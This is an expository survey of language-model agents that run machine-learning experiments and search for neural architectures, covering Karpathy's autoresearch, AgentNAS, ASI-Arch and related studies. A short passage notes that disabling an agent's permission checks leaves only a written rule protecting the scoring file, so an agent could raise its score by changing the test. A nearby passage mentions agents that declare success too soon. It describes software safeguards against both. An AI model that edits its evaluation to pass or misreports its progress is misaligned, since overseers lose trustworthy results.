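The training data affects which programs the model can write correctly. Gu and colleagues asked a small coding model for complete image classifiers. About 76% of its attempts for CIFAR-10 ran successfully, but only 13 of 2,000 did for a dataset of larger images. The search excludes any network that the model can't write without errors, even if the programming language allows it.

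The prompt steers the model toward some ideas and away from others. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) ran 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra with the same tools and problem, but gave each copy a profile from a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems. Without the profiles, the search stopped improving early. A few suggestions can also steer the model. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), a single agent did all the research jobs. The researchers added five example directions to its instructions before the last phase, and its experiments in that phase included versions of all five.

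The code template limits what the model can edit. In AlphaEvolve, the model can change only the code in marked sections. Yujian Liu's team let their agents change how the network stores and reads its memory but fixed its depth, width and feed-forward layers, so the agents could not have discovered that a deeper, narrower network works better.

The evaluator determines which designs are kept. ASI-Arch discards any design whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because a loss that low usually means the network has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict. This rule would also discard a real improvement of that size. When Yujian Liu's team scored designs on text prediction alone, the improvements carried over less reliably to other tasks.

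Much of the human work has moved from listing operations to writing tests. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's users typically provide the evaluator themselves. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. In many systems, people also choose the reading list, though a model can do some of this work. When GPT-5.5 compiled the literature summary for ASI-Arch, the search did about as well as it did with the one compiled by people. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a later system that starts with a similar summary of about 100 papers and also searches for training data and training algorithms.

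### New designs or recombinations

Xu and colleagues had a language model trace each component of ASI-Arch's designs to its source. It attributed 51.7% to published papers, 38.2% to lessons from earlier experiments in the search and 10.1% to original ideas. Among the 105 best designs, the original share was only 6.6%. Those designs relied mostly on convolutions and on gates, which control how much of a signal passes through. Both are common in published networks. The 10.1% may be too high, because an idea that looks original may come from a paper in the model's training data. The main search used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, so these shares may not apply to current models.

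Safdar and Saadeldin saw a similar pattern over about 100 experiments. Their agent rediscovered several well-known results and tended to stay close to familiar papers. But it also overturned a standard design choice for the unusual network it was working on, an image network that compares feature channels instead of positions in the image.

The best design from Yujian Liu's team, Context-First DeltaNet, falls in between. It adds a second memory, a single vector, to the matrix memory of an existing network, GDN2. Vector memories are as old as recurrent networks, so the parts are familiar even if the combination is new. The evidence for this design is stronger than for ASI-Arch's. The team gave every model the same total computation and rejected designs whose training steps took at least 1.2 times as long as GDN2's. At 1.3 billion parameters, the new design beat GDN2 in every category of test.

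An automated "novelty check" may establish very little. ASI-Arch compares each proposal with the five most similar earlier proposals from the same search, which catches repetition but cannot show that a design is new to the literature. The second reviewer in Yujian Liu's system considers published work, but it is also a language model and can miss a match. Novelty is easier to establish in mathematics, because many problems have a best known answer, while architectures have no comparable list of records. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75% of more than 50 such mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%.

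To judge whether a design is new, a reader can write it out as equations, without its invented name, and look for the same equations in older papers and code. If they appeared before the language model's training data ends, the model may have recalled them. Researchers can test whether the supposedly new part matters by removing it, retraining the network and checking whether the gain remains. They can also compare the design with the most obvious combination of the known parts, tuned equally well. Testing the system on a problem with few published solutions also helps. Angelica Chen and colleagues moved from image classifiers to the CLRS benchmark partly because PaLM might already have seen many convolutional networks.

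## Directing an agent's experiment loop with written instructions

Genesys and ASI-Arch surround their language models with a lot of custom software. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a much simpler setup called autoresearch. It consists of a small training program, a fixed test and a page of instructions in plain English. A general coding agent such as Claude or Codex reads the instructions, then edits the program and runs experiments until someone stops it.

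### The three files

Karpathy keeps the test, the code under test and the instructions in separate files:

| File | Contents | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| prepare.py | Data preparation, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the scoring code | Nobody |
| train.py | About 630 lines with the model, the optimizer and the training loop | The agent |
| program.md | The instructions | The person |

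The training program is a simplified nanochat that runs on one GPU. Each experiment trains for five minutes, not counting startup, however large the model is. The score is bits per byte on about 21 million tokens of validation text, according to *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total loss on the text}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes in the text}}$$

The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. Suppose one model has an average loss of 2.0 on tokens that average 4 bytes, and another has an average loss of 2.4 on tokens that average 5 bytes. Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts the loss to bits, so the first model scores 2.0 / (0.693 × 4) = 0.72 bits per byte and the second scores 2.4 / (0.693 × 5) = 0.69. The second model predicts the text better, although its loss per token is higher.

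### One pass through the loop

To start, the user types something like "have a look at program.md and let's kick off a new experiment". The agent reads the files, checks that the data is in place and opens a new branch in Git, a program that stores every version of the code. It runs the unmodified training program once to get a baseline. Then it repeats six steps:

1. Check which version of the code is current.
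2. Edit train.py to try an idea, and save the new version.
3. Run the training, sending its output to a log file so that it doesn't fill up the agent's working memory.
4. Read the score. If the run crashed, read the end of the log and try to fix the error, but give up after a few attempts.
5. Add a line to a results table with the version, the score, the memory used, a short description and the outcome (keep, discard or crash).
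6. Keep the new version if the score improved, and otherwise go back to the previous one.

The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. It stops any run that exceeds ten minutes and counts it as a failure.

Karpathy also asks the agent to weigh each gain against the code it adds. A gain of 0.001 bits per byte is probably not worth 20 lines of awkward code. If the same gain comes from deleting code, the instruction is "Definitely keep." A conventional search program would need a formula for this trade-off, whereas Karpathy could explain it with a few examples.

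Users can rewrite such rules for their own machines, but a rule that seems plausible may still be a poor one. A version of Karpathy's instructions for Apple computers lets the agent accept a slightly worse score if training becomes more than 25% faster. Because each test runs for a fixed time, the score already reflects the extra speed, so the rule makes sense only if the speed also helps later changes.

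### Two days on nanochat

The best-known result came from a private version of autoresearch, which Karpathy ran on a 12-layer nanochat model. According to *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026), the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped. Karpathy then applied them to a 24-layer model, and the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours, on a machine with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

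nanochat's *Leaderboard* gives the details of that confirmation. Karpathy trained the larger model five times, and it averaged 0.2690 on CORE, a combination of 22 tests on which GPT-2 scores 0.2565. Karpathy also reduced the amount of training text from 9.5 to 8.7 tokens per parameter. Using 8% less text probably accounts for most of the time saved.

gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) lists the main changes, and only two of them affected the architecture:

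| Change | Kind |
|---|---|
| A multiplier that makes attention more selective | Architecture |
| A wider view for layers that attend only to nearby text | Architecture |
| Regularization for the value embeddings, which had none | Training |
| Different averaging constants in AdamW | Training |
| A different weight-decay schedule | Training |
| Different starting weights | Training |

The multiplier corrects a side effect of normalization. nanochat normalizes the vectors that attention compares, which keeps their scores close together, so the softmax spreads attention too evenly. With scores of 1 and 0, for example, two positions get 73% and 27% of the attention. Multiplying the scores by 3 changes the shares to 95% and 5%.

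Neither architectural change introduced a new kind of layer, and Karpathy did not present the results as novel research. Some critics called the method a rediscovery of AutoML, the older practice of automating such tuning. Karpathy rejected that view on Hacker News but agreed that the agent's work at that point resembled hyperparameter tuning "in absence of more specific instructions".

### Specialists with a shared history

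Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, measured the effect of more specific instructions. They divided the work among specialist agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7. One of their tasks was OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, in which the code and the trained model must together fit into 16 megabytes. Training is limited to ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs, and evaluation to another ten.

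Ten specialists worked on this task, each in its own area, such as architecture, the optimizer or the tokenizer. A specialist's instructions cover what it may change, what belongs to the others and how large its changes should be. If the architecture specialist proposes changing a single number, its instructions read "you're probably in the wrong domain; pivot to a qualitative edit".

The specialists share a history of measured results. At the start of each session, an agent receives the best results so far, a summary of earlier hypotheses and their outcomes, and the ten latest trials. It also receives a short list of ideas that have failed in its own area. After a crash, the next agent sees the error message and the line of code that caused it.

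Ning and colleagues ran four setups for 200 trials each to separate the effects of roles and history. All four started from a public program that scored 1.0810 bits per byte.

| Setup | Best score | Improvements | Distinct ideas | Trials over the evaluation time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists with shared history | 1.0731 | 16 | 135 | 19.0% |
| Ten agents with identical instructions and shared history | 1.0745 | 10 | 41 | 59.0% |
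| One agent with history | 1.0754 | 14 | 62 | – |
| Ten specialists without history | 1.0774 | 3 | 122 | 61.5% |

The number of distinct ideas comes from grouping proposals with similar wording and computing

$$N = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

where p_i is the share of proposals in group i. If 200 proposals fell evenly into 40 groups, N would be 40. Role instructions more than tripled this number compared with identical instructions. Some of that increase may reflect vocabulary, since an optimizer specialist and a tokenizer specialist will use different words.

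Variety helped little without a history: the specialists who had none proposed almost as many distinct ideas but found only three improvements, the last at trial 75. Ning and colleagues note that the best program already used nearly all of its evaluation time, and that agents without a history kept proposing changes that pushed it over the limit. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the ten identical agents had the history and exceeded the limit almost as often. Each setup also ran only once, so the small gaps between the first three scores are weaker evidence than the much worse fourth score.

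The history made failed trials useful. In trial 587, a change to the loss function gave a good score, but the result was 2,056 bytes over the contest's size limit. Because the history recorded the exact excess, an agent could free enough space elsewhere, and in trial 596 the same idea fit under the limit with a slightly better score.

Ning and colleagues ran 1,197 trials in their three main runs, with no person choosing proposals or repairing failures. The agents kept 45 changes. About 13% of the trials came from architecture specialists or concerned architecture. The Parameter Golf score improved by 0.81%, and an image classifier reached 96% accuracy in 4.59% less time.

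Much of the third result, a 38.7% higher CORE score for a 12-layer nanochat model, came from training longer. One agent switched all the layers to faster attention code, and later agents used the time saved to train on more text, raising the target from 12 tokens per parameter to 130. Faster attention alone is unlikely to have freed that much time, so the original program had probably left most of its 90-minute limit unused.

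### Writing down a prediction before each run

An agent that explains a result only afterward can find a reason for almost any number. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, therefore make the agent commit itself first. Before each experiment, it must fill in a form with six items:

1. A hypothesis.
2. The settings it wants to change.
3. The part of the search space they belong to.
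4. The mechanism by which the change should help.
5. A comparison with the best earlier result.
6. A numerical result that would count as failure.

In one task, the agent tunes a small network that steers a simulated spacecraft to a target, and the score is the spacecraft's final distance from the target. The agent might propose a wider network, reasoning that the current one can't represent the steering rule accurately, and write that a distance above 0.3 meters would count against the idea. If the result is 0.4 meters, the record shows a failed prediction even if the agent later describes the run favorably.

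Over 57 experiments, the agent reduced the distance from about 16 meters to 0.094 meters. The best of 60 random trials reached 0.635 meters, although random search tried only shorter training runs. Jain and Linares did not test the agent without the predictions, so it is unknown how much the predictions helped. They probably helped little, because the history shown to the agent in these runs contained only earlier settings and scores, not the predictions. The software also judged each run against the previous best, without using the prediction.

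The predictions are still useful to a person reviewing the search, who can compare them with the results over dozens of runs and see whether the agent understood the network or found good settings by trial and error. The form adds little work to a training run. Ning and colleagues similarly require every trial their agents submit to include a hypothesis and the expected change in score.

### From an idea to a workshop paper

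The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI and academic collaborators introduced in 2024, automates more of the research process. Its first version started from a small machine-learning program that people had written. A language model proposed ideas for the program and searched an online database of papers to check whether each idea was new. It then edited the program, ran experiments and wrote a paper, which another language model reviewed.

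The second version, from 2025, does without the starting program and replaces the single line of experiments with a tree. Each node is a version of the experiment's code together with its results. The system develops several nodes in parallel, marks the ones that crash and extends the promising ones. The search has four stages:

1. Get a simple version of the experiment to work.
2. Tune its settings.
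3. Run the main experiments.
4. Remove parts one at a time to see which ones matter.

A language model picks the best node of each stage as the starting point for the next. This lets the system return to an earlier branch when a line of work fails, but it needs more runs per idea.

With the organizers' consent, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. People had picked the three from a larger set. One, which reported a negative result about a training method meant to help networks generalize, received an average review score of 6.33. That was high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew the paper as planned. Workshops accept papers more readily than the main conference does. The result shows that the system could produce a workshop-quality paper, but it doesn't show whether the system could find a better architecture.

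### Choices in setting up a loop

#### What the agent may edit

Limiting the agent to a single editable file makes every change easy to review and still lets the agent rewrite the whole model. Jain and Linares let their agent change only the values of 10 to 12 listed settings. This prevents it from damaging the simulator and allows the same settings to be sampled at random for comparison, but it also prevents the agent from adding a new operation. A search for new architectures therefore needs an agent that can edit the model code, though someone tuning a trusted model may prefer the list.

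Written limits may need software to enforce them. Karpathy recommends disabling the agent's permission checks so that it can work overnight, so only a written instruction protects the scoring file. In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), the software restores every pipeline file outside the agent's assigned area from a clean copy before each run. Ning and colleagues keep the scoring outside the code that the agents edit. Such safeguards take more work to build, but they prevent an agent from raising its score by changing the test.

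#### How much training each run gets

A fixed time limit allows a fair comparison between a small, fast model and a large, slow one and makes the cost of a night's work predictable, but the results depend on the hardware. A fixed amount of text would make runs easier to compare across machines but give slow models more time.

Short runs let an agent test more ideas but favor changes that improve the score quickly. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes a 10.5-hour autoresearch session that improved the score by 2.82%. The largest gain came from halving the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each weight update), which allows more updates in each five-minute run. Larger nanochat models need bigger batches, and Karpathy had doubled the batch size for a 26-layer model a month earlier.

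The results for attention conflict in a similar way. Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* reproduces the labels from a progress chart of 83 experiments, 15 of which the agent kept. Several of the kept changes narrowed the attention window in layers that attend only to nearby text, whereas the two-day run widened it. Five-minute runs are therefore a sensible way to find candidate settings, but the winning settings may be wrong for a larger model.

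#### What the agent remembers

The results table in autoresearch is short and easy to check, but it contains little about why a change failed. A modified version, *auto log research*, adds a file of confirmed findings and a ranked list of ideas, both kept between experiments. Longer notes help when a search outlasts the agent's working memory, but they can also preserve a mistaken conclusion that steers every later experiment away from a good idea.

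A person may also want to withhold information from the agent. Jain and Linares hide the target score and the known baseline so that their agent has to search for a good configuration instead of copying one from the problem description. This tests the agent better, but someone who only wants the best network has no reason to hide a good starting point.

#### One run at a time or many

When an agent runs one experiment at a time, each proposal can draw on all earlier results, and a single GPU is enough. In the Parameter Golf comparison, one agent completed 2.26 trials per hour and ten specialists together completed 18.15, so 200 trials would take about 88 hours with one agent and 11 hours with ten. The speedup was less than tenfold because the ten agents shared a pool of GPUs and had to wait for one another. The single agent found 14 improvements in its 200 trials, more than ten identical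 agents did, so parallel runs mainly save time unless the agents also have different instructions.

An agent working alone can get stuck on one idea. Ning and colleagues' lone agent spent 35 of its 200 trials on one group of similar proposals, and 32 of those trials crashed. An agent that keeps only immediate improvements also misses pairs of changes that help only in combination. Karpathy's instructions partly address this by suggesting that the agent combine ideas that nearly worked. Kahn reports that Karpathy wants later versions to use many agents in parallel, to imitate "a research community" instead of one doctoral student.

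A change that helped when the agent adopted it can become harmful as other changes accumulate. The AI company Prime Intellect had its agents remove the components of their best training recipes one at a time. One especially thorough round, which also retuned some settings, cut about 20 steps from the record training run. Removal tests made up about 5% of all runs.

#### When to stop

Karpathy leaves it to the person to decide when to stop. Once the loop has begun, the agent must follow the instruction "do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue". If it runs out of ideas, it should reread the code, look at the papers mentioned there or try something more radical. The rule against pausing keeps the agent from stopping at 1 a.m. to ask a question and wasting the rest of the night. But it sets no limit on cost, so it suits a single GPU better than a rented cluster.

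Ning and colleagues' software stops after 48 hours by default, or after four hours without an improvement. Such a rule saves money when progress slows. In Parameter Golf, the first 200 trials lowered the score by 0.0079 and the next 700 by only 0.0009. But the rule can also end a search just before a discovery.

Jain and Linares limit time, money, the number of experiments and consecutive failures. They also end the loop when the agent reaches the target or when six successful runs in a row bring no clear gain. The agent can request an earlier stop, but if it has not reached the target, the software allows this only after at least six experiments covering four parts of the search space. This condition is useful for agents that tend to declare success too soon.

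### What the person still writes

Karpathy supplied the scoring code and 630 lines of working training code before the agent began, in addition to the instructions in program.md. Verdent's *What is AutoResearch* omits this code when it describes program.md as "the human's entire contribution to the running system". A person who wants to run a similar loop has to provide both kinds of code as well as the instructions.

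The first part of the instructions is a goal that an agent can act on. In GitHub Next's Autoloop, a tool for improving code repeatedly, the user states in plain English what to optimize and names the files to change. The goal can also be an open research question. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers.

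The goal needs a metric that a program can compute often. "Make it faster" becomes usable once a script times the program and checks that it still works, since the agent could otherwise make it faster by breaking it. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used this approach on the company's template software, writing a prompt file and a script that ran the existing tests and reported benchmark scores. The programmer Simon Willison reports that about 120 experiments produced 93 saved changes, one of which cut the time for reading templates by about 12%.

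The person also decides which files the agent may edit, how long each run may take, how much memory and money it may use, and how to handle any trade-offs that the metric leaves out, such as the one in Karpathy's rule about ugly code. Ning and colleagues had to set the specialists' roles, the background notes, and the time and size limits before their agents ran the first trial.

Most loops need starting code that runs and gives a meaningful baseline. The starting code determines how much room there is for improvement and which ideas are easy to try. Karpathy's program already contained Muon and a modern transformer, so the agent could use the overnight run to improve them instead of rediscovering them. Ning and colleagues began Parameter Golf from a public record, which left less room for improvement but made each gain harder to dismiss as merely fixing a weak baseline.

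## Choosing between an agent and a conventional search

Critics said that autoresearch had rediscovered AutoML. According to Kahn, Karpathy replied that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison" with a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from its experiments and has internet access.

The critics have a good case. Conventional search programs also propose a change, test it and use the result to choose the next one, so learning from experiments is not new. Most of the main changes from Karpathy's two-day run were to training settings, and ordinary tuning software could have found those values. It could also have found the two architectural changes if someone had first listed them as options.

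Karpathy's best evidence came from a later round, which cut the time to match GPT-2 from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. In a Hacker News exchange between achierius and karpathy (2026), Karpathy says the agent added a "smear gate", which mixes information from the previous token into each token, and a new skip connection called "backout". Neither existed in the program as a setting to tune. The agent had been instructed to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a public project in which people compete to train a small language model quickly, so it borrowed these parts. A conventional tuner can't read another project's code and adapt a component from it.

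### A test on autoresearch itself

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested nine search methods on Karpathy's training program. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, and the team repeated every search with three random seeds. For the conventional methods, a script collected 14 settings from the program, and the researchers chose a range for each. The settings included the number of layers and the pattern of attention windows, so even the conventional methods could change part of the architecture.

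One of the tuners, TPE, compares the settings that scored well with those that scored badly and proposes values typical of the good ones. Another, CMA-ES, draws each candidate x from a bell-shaped distribution:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2 C)$$

Here μ is the current center of the search, σ sets how far candidates spread from it, and C records which settings tend to work well when changed together. CMA-ES updates all three as results come in.

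The unmodified program scored about 0.991 bits per byte. The table shows the average of the best scores from the three searches.

| Method | What it could change | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing settings | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| Qwen3.5-27B editing code | Whole program | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
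| Claude Opus 4.6 editing code | Whole program | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |

When the language model could only pick values for the 14 settings, it did worse than random search. It hardly moved away from its first few guesses, although only 1% of its runs ran out of GPU memory, compared with 56% for random search. Letting it edit the code worked much better, especially with a stronger model. Claude Opus 4.6 effectively tied with TPE, trailing by only 0.0002, about a tenth of the variation between seeds, though Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing still falls short of the best tuners.

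The best result came from a hybrid in which CMA-ES proposes every candidate. On 30% of trials, a language model receives the CMA-ES mean μ, step size σ, covariance matrix C and recent results, and may replace the proposal. In one case it changed a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better, and switched every layer to short attention windows. The hybrid works best when it uses the language model only occasionally. When Qwen3.5-27B took 80% of the trials, the score worsened to 0.9902.

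These results support the critics when the task is tuning a fixed list of settings. They are a weaker test of Karpathy's claim, because the models had no tools or internet access. Stronger models have also appeared since, and model strength mattered most for code editing.

### A model writes the search space and an algorithm searches it

AgentNAS, the system built by Jeong and colleagues, divides the work differently. It has three phases:

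1. A language model inspects the data and proposes networks together with their training settings, up to eight at a time. It may test up to 160 candidates. The best one becomes the "seed".
2. The model divides the seed into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. Some slots hold whole blocks of layers. Others sit between blocks, start out empty and can add an operation such as a normalization. A further slot scales the learning rate.
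3. Regularized evolution searches the combinations, with a second budget of 160 candidates.

Twenty slots with eight alternatives each give 8²⁰ (about 10¹⁸) combinations, roughly as many as the full DARTS space. An early trial with a slot for every operation had about 10⁹⁰ combinations, too many to search well.

The team tested AgentNAS on 17 tasks, from recognizing hand gestures to predicting the activity of DNA sequences. On seven of them, the researchers didn't tell the language model what the data represented, and it worked this out for only one. AgentNAS beat the published baselines on 11 tasks. The seed, which is the language model's own design, beat them on 10 by itself, so it accounted for most of the wins.

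The evolutionary phase helped most on Spherical, a set of photographs projected onto a sphere, where it cut the error from 45.08% to 38.71%. That run was unusually good, and over ten random seeds the average error fell only from 47.42% to 45.21%. Evolution brought no gain on DeepSEA, the DNA task, or on Darcy Flow, a task of predicting how a fluid moves, and it improved MultNIST, a handwritten-digit task, by just 0.01 points. Jeong and colleagues repeated six tasks with ten seeds each and found significant gains on three. A standard correction for testing six tasks at once would leave only one of these gains significant, the one on Chesseract, where the network predicts the result of a chess game from the board.

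On Darcy Flow, the cause was the search space. Every alternative that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for the most important layers kept the same central operation, so there were no meaningfully different options for evolution to select. Claude Opus 4.6 included a different version of that operation, and evolution selected it and improved the network.

#### When the language model stops improving

Language models improved their designs quickly and then leveled off. Jeong and colleagues extended some searches to as many as 480 model-designed candidates and compared them with evolutionary searches started from the point where the model had stalled. For several combinations of task and model, though not all, evolution kept finding improvements after the model had stopped. They suggest that a model generates each proposal afresh, while evolution systematically recombines parts that already work.

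#### The seed, the slots and the search algorithm

In another test, the team replaced the model's seed with a standard hand-designed network and built slots around it. The table compares the resulting test errors with those of einspace, the grammar-based search, when it started from the same network.

| Task | einspace, 500 candidates | Slots around the same network, 160 candidates | Model's own seed, 160 candidates |
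|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 66.37% | 53.51% | 45.08% |
| CIFARTile | 39.35% | 21.99% | 11.20% |
| Chesseract | 39.69% | 40.19% | 33.84% |
| Language | 3.16% | 3.35% | 0.85% |
| NinaPro (hand gestures) | 6.37% | 6.68% | 8.35% |

The slots gave large gains over the grammar on two tasks and slightly worse results on three. Designing a new seed helped more, except on NinaPro. The sixth task, Darcy Flow, is missing because the hand-designed network needed too much memory.

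Better training settings explain only part of the seed's advantage. When the model kept its first network for CIFARTile and used 160 trials to tune only the training settings, the error fell from 69.64% to 57.23%, compared with the 11.20% it reached when it also changed the network.

The choice of search algorithm mattered less than the choice of search space. Within the slots, random search and evolution each won three of the six tasks. On CIFARTile, random search reached 11.28% error after 160 candidates from the slots, compared with 69.10% after 1,000 candidates from the einspace grammar. This agrees with the older finding that a clever algorithm adds little in a well-designed space.

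All five language models tested could design good seeds, but weaker ones sometimes failed to build a usable search space. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote defective alternatives for the Language task, and the error rose from 2.44% to 52.88% after evolution. The spaces that Claude Haiku 4.5 built from its later Darcy Flow seed repeatedly failed the validity check.

AgentNAS cost an average of $58 per task, including $13 for the language model. Weight sharing needs much less computation. AgentNAS used 353 GPU-hours on Spherical, compared with 16.5 for a variant of DARTS, though the DARTS run used a faster type of GPU.

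### What counts as architecture in 10,469 experiments

Language-model agents may spend most of their effort on settings even when they are free to change the network. Li argues that the two agents in the dashcam study did real architecture search. The main evidence is an analysis of variance, which groups runs by architecture and asks how much of the variation in scores lies between the groups:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between group averages}}{\text{total variation}}$$

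If every run with the same architecture got the same score, η² would be 1. Li found an η² of 0.94, so architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores, and everything else, mainly training settings, explained the other 6%.

This figure comes from 838 of the 10,469 experiments, because most of the others ran before the last bug fix or lacked usable records. It also depends on how often the agents tried each design. When Li drew ten runs from each of 11 groups, the share fell to 50%.

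Most of the effect came from the choice of pretrained model used to turn video frames into numbers. Among runs that used the best one, V-JEPA 2, the choice of network that processed the sequence of frames explained only 3.5% of the variation. But people had put all six pretrained models on the list, and a conventional search can pick the right one. The best runs from a random search also used V-JEPA 2. The agents went beyond the list once, when they combined features from three pretrained models, and the best result from doing so ranked tenth.

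A high η² also doesn't show that the agents searched well, because it measures only how much the options differ. To test how well they searched, Li compared them with 172 random configurations. After 50 runs, the best average precision (a detection score with a maximum of 1) was 0.985 for the agents and 0.965 for random search. This gap overstates the agents' advantage, because Li started counting their runs after the last bug fix, when they had already seen thousands of results, while random search started with none.

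### Forbidding the agent to change the architecture

A cleaner way to separate architecture from settings is to run the same agent with and without permission to change the network. Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, did this with a version of autoresearch in which GPT-5.4 was the agent. The study used small transformers of about 8.6 million parameters and 3,106 five-minute training runs under four conditions:

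- The full agent could change the architecture and the settings.
- The settings-only agent had instructions not to touch the architecture.
- A random search drew architectures from a fixed list and left the settings alone.
- The fixed condition trained the original program unchanged.

Wijaya then split the agent's total gain into two parts, where B is the average best score in bits per byte:

$$B_{\text{fixed}} - B_{\text{agent}} = \underbrace{(B_{\text{fixed}} - B_{\text{settings}})}_{\text{settings}} + \underbrace{(B_{\text{settings}} - B_{\text{agent}})}_{\text{architecture}}$$

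On English text, the fixed program scored 1.153, the settings-only agent 1.147 and the full agent 1.123, so most of the gain came from changes to the architecture. The other two kinds of data were proteins and SMILES strings, which describe drug-like molecules as short lines of text.

| Data | Total gain | Share from settings | Share from architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 0.0299 | 19% | 81% |
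| SMILES | 0.0102 | 151% | −51% |
| Proteins | 0.0098 | 6% | 94% |

The negative share means that on SMILES the settings-only agent did better than the full agent (0.581 against 0.586). The difference between their final scores was not significant (p = 0.246). The p = 0.001 given for this result in the paper's abstract comes from comparing the settings-only agent with the unchanged program. The settings-only agent did improve significantly faster over the whole search, so the full agent probably wasted trials on a network that was already good enough. On proteins, neither share was distinguishable from chance.

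On English text, the full agent's lead over random architectures was not significant either. Changing the architecture clearly helped there, but there is weaker evidence that a language model was needed to find the changes.

#### Whether the designs transferred

The agent's best architectures differed by type of data. For example, its networks for SMILES were wider and shallower. But Wijaya found that all 41 of the agent's innovations could be transferred to the other data types with a loss of less than 1%, so the SMILES networks were not specially suited to molecules. Wijaya attributes the differences to the agent's search taking a different path on each type of data. Several of the most useful changes, such as gated feed-forward layers, were already common in language models.

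The 1% threshold is generous for gains this small. The full agent improved the SMILES score by only 1.7% in total, and on proteins the four conditions differed by less than 0.3%, so a design could lose its entire advantage there and still pass. Still, no design failed badly on other data.

Wijaya recommends tuning only the settings when the data has fewer than 100 distinct tokens and sequences shorter than 500, and searching the full architecture when both numbers exceed 1,000. This is a reasonable first guess, but it is based on three datasets and one size of model. The five-minute runs were also only a rough guide to longer training, since the rankings of 20 SMILES architectures after five minutes and after two hours had a correlation of 0.54.

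### How much the workflow matters

Safdar and Saadeldin followed one agent for about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours. Its first experiment raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.67% to 91.08%, which was 79.5% of its total improvement on that dataset. The change gave each attention block a feed-forward part, which standard transformers already have, and required only changing an existing setting. Much of the agent's apparent success therefore came from a weak starting point.

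Progress soon slowed. Of experiments 14 to 42, only six helped, by an average of 0.17 points. The researchers then gave the agent access to published papers, allowed it to change the code and asked for new mechanisms. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy rose from 95.10% to 96.59%. Because the researchers made all three changes at once, access to papers may not have caused the improvement.

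Even with a literature search, the agent rarely used recent or less-cited papers. After a bold idea failed, it made only small changes for several turns, even though its instructions allowed another bold attempt. Near the end, it wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another variation on its existing block.

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the agent's caution and attachment to familiar papers mainly to the language model. They attribute its habit of always building on its current best design to the workflow. Their loop used the same keep-or-discard rule as autoresearch, so the agent couldn't develop two designs side by side or return to an earlier one. They suggest developing several designs at once and requiring an untried mechanism every few experiments. They judged these causes from one run, without a controlled comparison.

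A controlled comparison was more favorable to the simple loop. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave six research agents the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor, so that only their search strategies differed. Over 18 machine-learning tasks, autoresearch's keep-or-discard rule had an average normalized improvement of 0.192, compared with 0.193 for the tree search from the second version of The AI Scientist. A more theoretically grounded tree search came last.

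The simple rule did well on tasks where many small changes helped and stalled on tasks where few did. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts with the simple rule and explores several branches once progress stalls, and it beat all six. They tested it on the same benchmark that had suggested the idea, so it still needs to be tested on new tasks. The variety of an agent's solutions was not significantly correlated with its final score, which is a reason to add variety only after progress has stalled.

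### Which method suits which problem

| Problem | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| A trusted network with a list of settings to tune | A conventional tuner such as TPE or CMA-ES, perhaps with a language model proposing 10% to 30% of the trials |
| Ready-made parts to combine within limits on speed or memory | A conventional solver or evolutionary search, with timings from the target hardware |
| Unfamiliar data and no suitable network | A language model to design a network, then evolution or random search over alternatives that the model writes |
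| A working network that may need a new operation | A coding agent with access to papers and other projects' code |
| An agent that has stopped improving | Several parallel designs, or a conventional search around the best one |

The choice can depend on how strong the available model is. In tests by Ferreira and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced broken code in 87% to 94% of its attempts to edit the training program. A 0.8-billion-parameter model also edited code poorly but worked well as an adviser to CMA-ES. A team with a weak model is therefore better off using it to suggest values than to edit code.

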